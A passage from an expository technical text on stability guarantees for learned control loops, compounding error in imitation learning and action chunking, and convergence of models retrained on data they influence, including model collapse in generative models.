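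If the model is wrong, the constant K matters again. Suppose the true factor is 1.3. The surprise now includes 0.1x, so a small part of the network's output returns to its input. The machine and basic controller together have a gain of 1/(1 − 0.3) = 1.43, and the small-gain condition requires 1.43 × 0.1 × K < 1, so K must be below 7. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) also describes Lipschitz bounds on recurrent equilibrium networks as essential for stability when the model doesn't match reality.

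Even with an exact model, the loop may no longer be contracting if the machine is nonlinear, the sensors measure only part of its state, and unknown disturbances occur. Barbara and colleagues prove a weaker property for this case: the effect of the unknown disturbances stays bounded. *Neural Networks in the Loop* (Manchester, Wang and Barbara, 2026) reviews other ways to use such networks, including state estimators that provably converge.

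### How imitation errors compound

Developers often train robots by imitation. An expert demonstrates a task, and a network learns to predict the expert's action in each situation. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised learning on the demonstrations. The network may predict very accurately in states the expert visited, but when it controls the robot, each small error leads to a slightly different state, where later errors may be larger.

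If the learned policy forms a stable loop with the robot, the damage is limited. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the error during execution is then at most

C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ)

times the total error on the expert's states. Here L is the policy's Lipschitz constant, C plays the role of the overshoot and ρ is the factor by which differences shrink per step. With C = 1, L = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the factor is 30, however long the task lasts.

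One might expect the loop to be stable if the robot is stable on its own and also stable under the expert's control. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this isn't enough. They construct problems where both conditions hold, the dynamics and the expert are smooth, and a learner can predict the expert's actions to within an error of about ε. Yet for every learning algorithm that produces smooth policies from demonstrations alone, there is a problem on which the execution error is at least of the order of

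min(1.05^H · ε, 1/(ML²)),

where H is the number of steps and M limits how fast the policy's slope changes. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The result covers policies that add random noise, as long as the noise doesn't depend on the state.

The theorem already assumes a Lipschitz bound on the policy, so imposing one can't fix the problem. In fact, a smaller L raises the level at which the guaranteed error stops growing.

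### The two-system proof

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations but need different corrections. For one choice of the construction's parameter, the systems are as follows.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next x₁ | 1.4x₁ + 0.6x₂ + u₁ | −0.9x₁ + 0.6x₂ + u₁ |
| Next x₂ | −0.6x₁ + 0.2x₂ + u₂ | 0.2x₂ + u₂ |
| Expert's u₁ | −1.4x₁ − 0.6x₂ | 0.9x₁ − 0.6x₂ |
| Expert's u₂ | 0.6x₁ | 0 |

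Both systems are stable with no control input, and each is stable under its own expert. Near the target, every demonstration has x₁ = 0. Both experts then apply u₁ = −0.6x₂ and u₂ = 0, so x₁ stays at 0 and each step multiplies x₂ by 0.2. The demonstrations therefore don't show which system the learner is controlling or how the expert responds when x₁ isn't 0.

A learner that copies the visible behaviour must still choose some response to x₁, say u₁ = ax₁ − 0.6x₂. Each step then multiplies an error in x₁ by 1.4 + a in system 1 and by −0.9 + a in system 2. System 1 is stable only if a is between −2.4 and −0.4, and system 2 only if a is between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value of a stabilises both. The best compromise, a = −0.25, makes errors grow by a factor of 1.15 per step in either system, or about 1,080-fold in 50 steps.

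The learner has to imitate the expert, even though doing nothing would be safe. In system 1, the influence of x₂ on x₁ keeps the uncontrolled system stable, and copying the action −0.6x₂ cancels that influence.

The proof also needs a first error in x₁. Half the demonstrations therefore start in another region, where the expert's action follows a complicated curve that the learner can only approximate. After one step, the expert lands exactly on the target and the learner lands slightly to one side. A learner with access to the dynamics could avoid this failure by considering only policies that stabilise them.

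Simchowitz and colleagues tested a four-dimensional version of the construction with 8,192 demonstrations and up to 32 steps. As training by behaviour cloning continued, the policy's prediction error on held-out demonstrations fell while its error in the closed loop rose. Random actions outperformed every learned policy because the system's own stability kept their effects from accumulating. The theoretical failure can therefore happen with ordinary training, but the researchers designed the system to be difficult, so the test doesn't measure how common the failure is on real robots.

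If the system is unstable without control, error can grow as 2^H over a task of H steps for any learner that relies only on demonstrations, even one whose policy is random, abrupt or based on the whole history. The proof of this requires a state with many dimensions, about 37 for a task of 50 steps.

### Why discrete actions are different

Errors compound much more slowly when the actions come from a finite list, such as chess moves or the tokens of a language model. Suppose a learner picks a different action from the expert with probability ε at each step on the expert's path. The chance of leaving that path within H steps is at most Hε. If the penalty at each step is at most 1, the expected total penalty from leaving the path is at most H²ε. With ε = 0.00001 and H = 100, this is 0.1. Simchowitz and colleagues cite later work in which the right loss function removes the dependence on H in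 some settings.

This argument assumes the learner is exactly right most of the time. A learner that predicts a steering angle may always be within a thousandth of a degree of the expert's angle but almost never match it exactly, so ε is practically 1. Rounding the angles to a grid doesn't solve the problem, because the rounding errors can also grow exponentially.

### Ways to avoid exponential growth

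In the experiment, diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, had lower error than plain behaviour cloning. Action chunking predicts several actions at once and carries them out without using new observations. Chunks of four or eight actions reduced the error further and kept it from growing exponentially.

A one-variable example shows how such policies can fall outside the theorem. Suppose the next state is either 1.2x + u or −1.2x + u, and the learner doesn't know which. A policy u = kx multiplies the state by 1.2 + k in the first case and −1.2 + k in the second, and at least one of these factors is 1.2 or more in size. But a policy that alternates between u = −1.2x and u = 1.2x succeeds in both cases, because the right action reduces the state to zero even if the wrong one has first multiplied its size by 2.4.

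Choosing between the two actions at random also works most of the time. After ten steps, there is about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the error hasn't reached zero, but if it hasn't, it is more than 6,000 times its original size. The randomness depends on the state, as it can in a diffusion policy but not in one that adds fixed noise. For a broader class of smooth random policies, Simchowitz and colleagues could prove only a weaker lower bound, in which large errors are rare.

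Better data can help without a more complex policy. If the expert's states are spread smoothly over a region instead of along a thin path, the demonstrations show how the expert recovers from small deviations. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the execution error of ordinary behaviour cloning then grows only in proportion to H, provided that the expert stabilises the system and the prediction error is small enough. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) shows that adding random noise to the expert's actions during the demonstrations can provide examples of these recoveries, without the expert having to return later to correct the learner's mistakes.

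### The debate about action chunking

The same paper proves that sufficiently long chunks keep the loop stable if the system is stable on its own. Roughly, an error shrinks while a chunk runs, and the chunk has to last long enough to offset the growth the next decision can cause. If a new decision can multiply an error by 5 and the system shrinks errors by a factor of 0.8 per step, eight steps are enough, because 5 × 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.84, which is below 1. With a factor of 0.95, it takes 32 steps. In an unstable system, running without new observations gives errors more time to grow.

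Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* They compared chunking with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. In their worst-case analysis, the system and the policy each have a Lipschitz constant of 1. An ordinary policy can then double an error at every step, so the error can grow by a factor of 2^H over H steps. If k actions in a row depend on the same state, each adds at most one more copy of the error in that state, so the error grows by a factor of at most k + 1 over k steps, and at most (k + 1)^(H/k) over H steps. For 100 steps and k = 10, the bound is about 3 × 10¹⁰ instead of 10³⁰. They prove the same upper bound for delayed policies.

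The table shows success rates on simulated manipulation tasks. The last column is for a policy that picks its delay at random at each step.

| Tasks | One action at a time | Action chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

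On Libero-90, a fixed delay was enough to beat chunking, partly because people pause, for example to check their grip on a drawer handle before pulling it. A policy can't tell from the current image alone how long the pause has lasted, but it can from an older one. On the Robomimic tasks, a fixed delay wasn't enough. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that chunking also works like an ensemble, because it combines predictions from observations of different ages, and the results for random delays support this. Compounding error therefore explains only part of chunking's success, and a higher success rate isn't evidence that a loop has become stable.

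Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested whether small errors shrink while a chunk of actions runs. On twelve simulated manipulation tasks, Goyal slightly changed one action, replayed the rest as before and measured how the distance between the two runs changed. A state counted as stable only if the fitted rate implied that this distance at least halved over the measured window, and as unstable only if it at least doubled. In both cases, the rate also had to be clearly different from zero.

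Over 24 steps, at most 5.5% of the states in any test were stable, while 3% to 31% were unstable. The rest showed no clear trend. Letting the policy choose a new action at every step often stopped small changes from growing but rarely made them shrink. These results are strong evidence against assuming a single shrinkage factor for a whole task, though they don't show which chunk length works best.

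The result also depended heavily on how many steps were measured. In demonstrations of a simple lifting task, 69.7% of states were unstable over the first eight steps and 21.1% over 24. The runs usually separated quickly and then stayed about the same distance apart, so the shorter measurement covered mostly the initial separation.

### How to measure the growth rate

A tester with a simulator, or a machine that can safely repeat a run, can use a similar method on any closed loop:

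1. Choose starting states from real runs of the policy, including difficult moments such as first contact with an object.
2. Run the loop twice from each state with the same random draws and outside inputs. Without a perturbation, the two runs should match. If they don't, their distance is the noise level.
3. Repeat the second run with a small change to the starting state. If the state can't be set directly, change the first action instead.
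4. Record the distance between the runs at every step, in units that matter for the task.
5. Plot the logarithm of the distance against time and fit a straight line. Its slope is the growth rate λ. If λ is positive, errors double about every 0.69/λ steps.
6. Repeat with perturbations ten times smaller and ten times larger. Fit only the steps where the distance is above the noise level and scales with the perturbation.
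7. Try several directions and at least two window lengths, and report the window with every rate.

The slope alone would not show the 39-fold growth in the two-variable loop, so the tester should also report the largest ratio of a later distance to the initial one. Adding up the ratios from all steps gives a rough estimate of how far a small error repeated at every step could push the system. For the two-variable loop, perturbing x₂ gives a total of about 1,000.

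Like a search for adversarial examples, this test can't prove that a policy is safe. To rule out that small changes grow from untested states, you need a contraction or small-gain proof that covers the whole operating region.

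## Checking a model retrained on data it has influenced

A model's predictions can change the data that developers use to train its successor. If a lender's model rates an applicant as risky, the lender charges more interest, which makes default more likely, and the next model learns from the outcome. Likewise, people click more often on videos that a recommender ranks highly. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls predictions that influence their own target performative, and gives conditions under which repeated retraining settles on one model.

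### The distribution map and its sensitivity

The distribution map D gives the data that will appear once developers deploy a particular model. If θ stands for the model's parameters, D(θ) is the resulting distribution of inputs and outcomes. The sensitivity s is a Lipschitz bound on this map:

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ s · ‖θ − θ′‖.

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that data points have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The distribution of credit lines moves by 3 if every applicant closes three, and also if half of them close six and the rest close none.

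In a credit-scoring simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, applicants adjust the features they can manipulate until a further change would leave them worse off. This shifts each of those features by s times its weight in the model.

### Deriving the convergence condition

Let G(θ) be the model that best fits the data D(θ). Each round of retraining replaces θ with G(θ). Suppose two models are a distance d apart.

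1. Their data distributions differ by at most sd.
2. Smoothness β now limits how fast the loss gradient changes as a data point moves. At any fixed model, the average gradients on the two distributions therefore differ by at most βsd.
3. The best model for the first distribution has an average gradient of zero there, so its gradient on the second is at most βsd.
4. With strong convexity m, the gradient at a distance r from the best model is at least mr. The best model for the second distribution is therefore at most βsd/m away.

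Retraining thus has a Lipschitz bound of sβ/m. If this is below 1, retraining is a contraction and repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, which further retraining leaves unchanged. Convergence can still be slow. Reducing an initial difference a thousandfold takes up to 10 rounds when sβ/m is 0.5, 66 when it is 0.9 and 688 when it is 0.99. For a lender that retrains every month, 66 rounds take five and a half years.

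Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions does.

| Missing assumption | Example | What retraining does |
|---|---|---|
| Strong convexity | Loss yθ, with θ between −1 and 1 and y = sθ | Alternates between −1 and 1 |
| Smoothness | Loss C·max(−1, yθ) + (m/2)(θ − 1)², with a large C and y = sθ | Alternates between 2 and −1/(2s) if it starts at 2 |
| sβ/m below 1 | Loss (y − θ)², with y = 1 + sθ and s above 1 | Moves away from the stable point without limit |
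| Finite sensitivity | Loss (y − θ)², with y = 1 if θ is below ½ and y = 0 otherwise | Alternates between 0 and 1 |

The first two failures can occur however small s is. In the first, a slightly positive θ makes y slightly positive, and the loss yθ is then lowest at θ = −1. That makes y negative, so the next model is θ = 1. A small change in the data can cause a large change in the model because the loss has no curvature to limit it.

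A loop that violates the condition may still converge. Suppose a model predicts two averages. The first equals μ₁ + 5θ₂, where θ₂ is the prediction for the second, and the second always equals μ₂. The sensitivity is 5, but the predictions match both averages within two rounds of retraining.

### A stable loop can still amplify

Let the lender's model predict a single number θ, the default rate in percent. Without the model the rate would be μ, and each predicted percentage point adds s points through higher interest. The actual rate is then μ + sθ. For squared error β equals m, so the condition is simply s < 1. Retraining replaces θ with μ + sθ and converges to

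μ/(1 − s).

With μ = 2 and s = 0.9, the stable prediction of 20% is exactly right, but the predictions cause 18 of those 20 points. If μ rises to 2.1, the stable prediction rises to 21%, so the loop multiplies a small lasting change in μ by ten. It multiplies a persistent error in measuring μ by the same factor. At s = 1.1, a deviation from the stable point grows about 117-fold in 50 rounds.

Some predictions instead push the outcome in the opposite direction. If a traffic service predicts an empty road, drivers fill it. Suppose raising the prediction by one point lowers the outcome by 0.9 points. The sensitivity is still 0.9, because it is measured as a distance, which has no sign. But the stable prediction is now μ/1.9, so the loop roughly halves a lasting error in μ. The tenfold amplification is therefore the worst case for a sensitivity of 0.9.

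### Estimating the sensitivity

Developers rarely know s. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows how to calculate the feedback strength from three successive models when responses are linear in the prediction. In the lender example, starting from a prediction of 2, retraining gives 3.8 and then 5.42. The changes are 1.8 and 1.62, so the feedback strength is 1.62/1.8 = 0.9. The developer can then calculate the stable point without waiting for retraining to reach it.

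This works only if nothing else changes. If μ rises from 2 to 2.2 before the second retraining, the third model is 5.62 and the ratio becomes 1.01, so the loop wrongly appears unstable. Errors in estimating s matter most when s is close to 1. If the estimate is 0.9 but could be off by 0.05, the amplification could be anywhere from 6.7 to 20. It is safer to deploy two slightly different models to randomly chosen groups at the same time and compare the outcomes, provided the groups don't influence each other.

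Some systems have no finite s to estimate. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. It cites Wisconsin data in which the likelihood of graduating jumps at that cutoff. If many students have the same features, a tiny change to the model can move them all across the cutoff at once.

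### Conditions for neural networks

The condition also requires a loss that is strongly convex in the model's parameters, which a neural network's loss usually isn't. But squared error is strongly convex in the prediction itself. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, therefore measure how the data respond to changes in predictions. Their condition is

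√(Ck) · M/m < 1.

Here m is the strong convexity constant of the loss as a function of the prediction, and M is the largest size of that function's gradient. C limits how much rarer any kind of input can become when a model is deployed. The sensitivity k limits the χ² divergence between the data distributions that two models produce to at most k times the mean squared difference between their predictions. The χ² divergence averages the squared relative difference between two probability densities.

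The χ² divergence is stricter than the Wasserstein distance. It is infinite if a new model leads to data that were impossible under the old one, for example when every applicant reports a number that nobody reported before. Mofakhami and colleagues showed that the Wasserstein distance would not be enough by constructing a loop in which retraining alternates between two models, no matter how small the Wasserstein sensitivity is.

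The formula applies when any weighted average of two prediction functions the model can represent is also one it can represent. For a network without this property, the condition for squared error is twice as strict, and retraining converges only to the neighbourhood of a stable model. The better the network can fit the data, the smaller this neighbourhood is.

In a loan simulation, rejected applicants replace the features they can change with those of another applicant. The chance of rejection is the predicted risk plus a constant δ, and the theory guarantees convergence when δ is above 0.67. A small network converged at δ = 0.7 and 0.9. But at δ = 0.7, every applicant has at least a 70% chance of rejection whatever the model predicts. The guarantee therefore covers only feedback loops where predictions have a fairly weak influence on the data.

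### Mixtures of models

When feedback is stronger, finding a single stable model may be impractical even if one exists. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, proved that this can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which probably has no efficient algorithm. The result holds once sβ/m exceeds 1 by a small amount that depends on the required accuracy, even with squared error and a linear response. Adding a penalty to increase m can bring the ratio below 1, but they warn that it may also remove the meaningful stable models.

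Farina and Perdomo avoid this difficulty by choosing at random among several models. Such a mixture is stable if no single model has a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. Farina and Perdomo proved that any no-regret algorithm yields a stable mixture for any distribution map.

Regret is the total loss of the deployed models minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight, on the same data. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that the average regret per round approaches zero, even if an opponent picks each data point after seeing the current model. This guarantee therefore covers people who react to predictions. The rest of the proof shows that differences between the sampled losses and their expected values cancel on average.

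The example in which y jumps at θ = ½ has no single stable model. Retraining on all the data so far, instead of only the latest, gives the models 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖ and so on, which approach ½. About half the outcomes are 1 and half are 0, so no single prediction does better than ½ on the combined data. For a model like this, with predictions and outcomes between 0 and 1, the theorem guarantees that the expected loss of a mixture of 100 models is within 0.056 of that of the best single model on the same data, or within 0.008 for a mixture of 1,000.

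Deploying 1,000 models is often impractical. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a method that repeatedly cuts away part of the space of possible parameters. To reach an error of η with d parameters, the method needs about d · log(1/η) deployments, ignoring smaller factors. The paper also proves that no method can use far fewer in the worst case when η is small. The method produces a mixture of models, and if sβ/m is at most 1, averaging their parameters gives a single stable model.

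These results remove the restrictions on how people respond, but the method with few deployments and the standard no-regret guarantees both require a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. The method also needs more deployments as the number of parameters d grows, so it could suit a scoring model with 20 parameters but not one with a million.

### Retraining under strong feedback

Hardt takes a different approach, which assumes that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. Suppose the time people spend watching a video is

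α · quality + s · score,

where the score is the model's current prediction. If developers rescale the scores to a fixed overall size after each round, the list of scores becomes proportional to the list of qualities, however large s is. If φ is the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors, each round multiplies tan(φ/2) by at most s/(α + s). With α = 0.1 and s = 0.9, an initial angle of 90 degrees shrinks to less than 5 degrees within 30 rounds.

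Penalising large predictions has a similar effect. In the lender example with μ = 2 and s = 1.1, adding 0.5θ² to the squared error changes the update to (2 + 1.1θ)/1.5. Retraining then converges to a prediction of 5%, but the actual default rate at that prediction is 7.5%. Such an error may be harmless when ranking videos but not when pricing loans.

Even the ranking can be wrong if feedback varies between items. Suppose one video has a quality of 1 and a feedback strength of 0.2, while another has a quality of 0.8 and a feedback strength of 0.5. Without a penalty, their scores converge to 1/0.8 = 1.25 and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so the worse video ranks higher. "Quality" in this theory also means whatever part of the response the model doesn't influence, so if people click on misleading titles regardless of rank, the retrained model learns to favour them.

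### Stability and quality

A developer can test whether a deployed model is stable by collecting data under it, training a new model on those data and checking whether the new model fits them better than the deployed one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, compare stable models to echo chambers because the data a stable model produces never contradict it. Even if a model passes this test, a different model might do better on the data that it would itself produce.

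Suppose a model always predicts θ, a number between −1 and 1, and the outcome is equally likely to be √(10 − 2θ²) or −√(10 − 2θ²). The average outcome is always 0, so retraining with squared error settles on θ = 0 after one round. The sensitivity is at most 0.71, so the convergence condition holds. But the expected loss after deploying θ is 10 − θ², which is highest at the stable model, θ = 0, and lowest at θ = −1 and θ = 1.

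Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model is at most 2Ls/m from the model with the lowest loss after deployment, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the data. In this example the bound is about 5.9, which is useless because no two models are more than 2 apart. The bound is informative only when s is small compared with m/L.

Stability also doesn't guarantee a good outcome for anyone. If the lender's default rate is 2 + 1.1θ, capped at 100%, the only stable single model predicts that everyone will default, and everyone does. Stable mixtures have the same limitation because they are defined by comparing models only on data that the mixture has already influenced.

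### Generative models trained on their own output

A similar loop arises when text or images from a generative model end up in the training data of later models. The resulting loss of quality or variety is called model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes collapse as inevitable without real data and generally irreversible. In the limit, a language model trained only on its predecessors' output produces a single outcome.

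Limited samples are one cause. If a word makes up one in 1,000 words, a sample of 1,000 words has a 37% chance of missing it. A model that learns word frequencies only from a sample without the word never produces it, so models trained only on that model's output can't learn it either. Hardt's analysis shows that with unlimited data and perfect training, a model trained on its own output wouldn't change.

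Generation settings can speed up the loss. At a temperature of 0.8, a model that has learned to give one of two answers 10% of the time gives it 6% of the time. After five rounds of training on such output, that answer's share is about 0.1%. If 10% of the training data in each round is real, the share can't fall below 1%, because the real data alone contribute that much.

More generally, let λ be the share of generated data in each round, the rest being fresh real data. Hardt shows that each round of retraining multiplies the difference from the real distribution by λ, so retraining is a contraction whenever λ is below 1. Errors of at most e per round from imperfect training therefore add up to at most e/(1 − λ), which is 100e with 1% real data. The formula also implies that a collapsed model can recover once fresh data arrive, so collapse is irreversible only if the real data are gone.

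Experiments with diffusion models are consistent with this. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that the distribution stayed stable when 90% of the data in each round was fresh. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that truncating the diffusion process causes progressive drift even without other errors.

### Replacing or accumulating data

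Many developers add new data to the old. Suppose each round adds a batch of generated data as large as the original real dataset, so the batch added in round t makes up 1/(t + 1) of the pool. If the sampling errors are independent, the variance of the pool's average never exceeds about 1.64 times the variance of the original dataset's average (the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …). If each batch replaces the last instead, the variance grows by the original amount every round.

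Errors that always point in the same direction, such as leaving out rare words, don't cancel. In an accumulating pool of data, they add up to 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows slowly but without limit. Accumulation therefore helps much more against random errors than against systematic ones. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) also notes that accumulating data prevents collapse only under further conditions.

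Accumulation also makes early mistakes slow to correct. If 10% of the data added each round is real, Hardt's formula implies that an error in the original pool takes roughly 1,000 rounds to halve. If each round's data replaces the old pool instead, with the same share of real data, the error halves in seven rounds.

### What researchers still dispute

Researchers disagree about how much real data is enough. Hardt proves that, if training is perfect, any fixed share of real data brings the model back to the real distribution. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small fixed shares are not enough and that more real data is needed than earlier work implied. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

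Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. An error of 100e is bounded, so the loop may count as stable under a theorem's definition, but a model with that error could be useless. Likewise, a small amount of biased synthetic data can stop further improvement without making the model worse than its predecessor. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a stricter test, under which a model has collapsed if its loss is much higher than that of a model trained on the same amount of real data.

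Collapse in loops with no real data is therefore weak evidence about what will happen to a developer who keeps the original data and keeps adding new human text. But a proof that errors stay bounded doesn't show that this developer's next model will be good. The stricter test checks this directly, if there is enough real data to train the comparison model. An easier check is to track rare words, names and topics across successive models, since Xie and Hu report that performance on rare cases deteriorates early.
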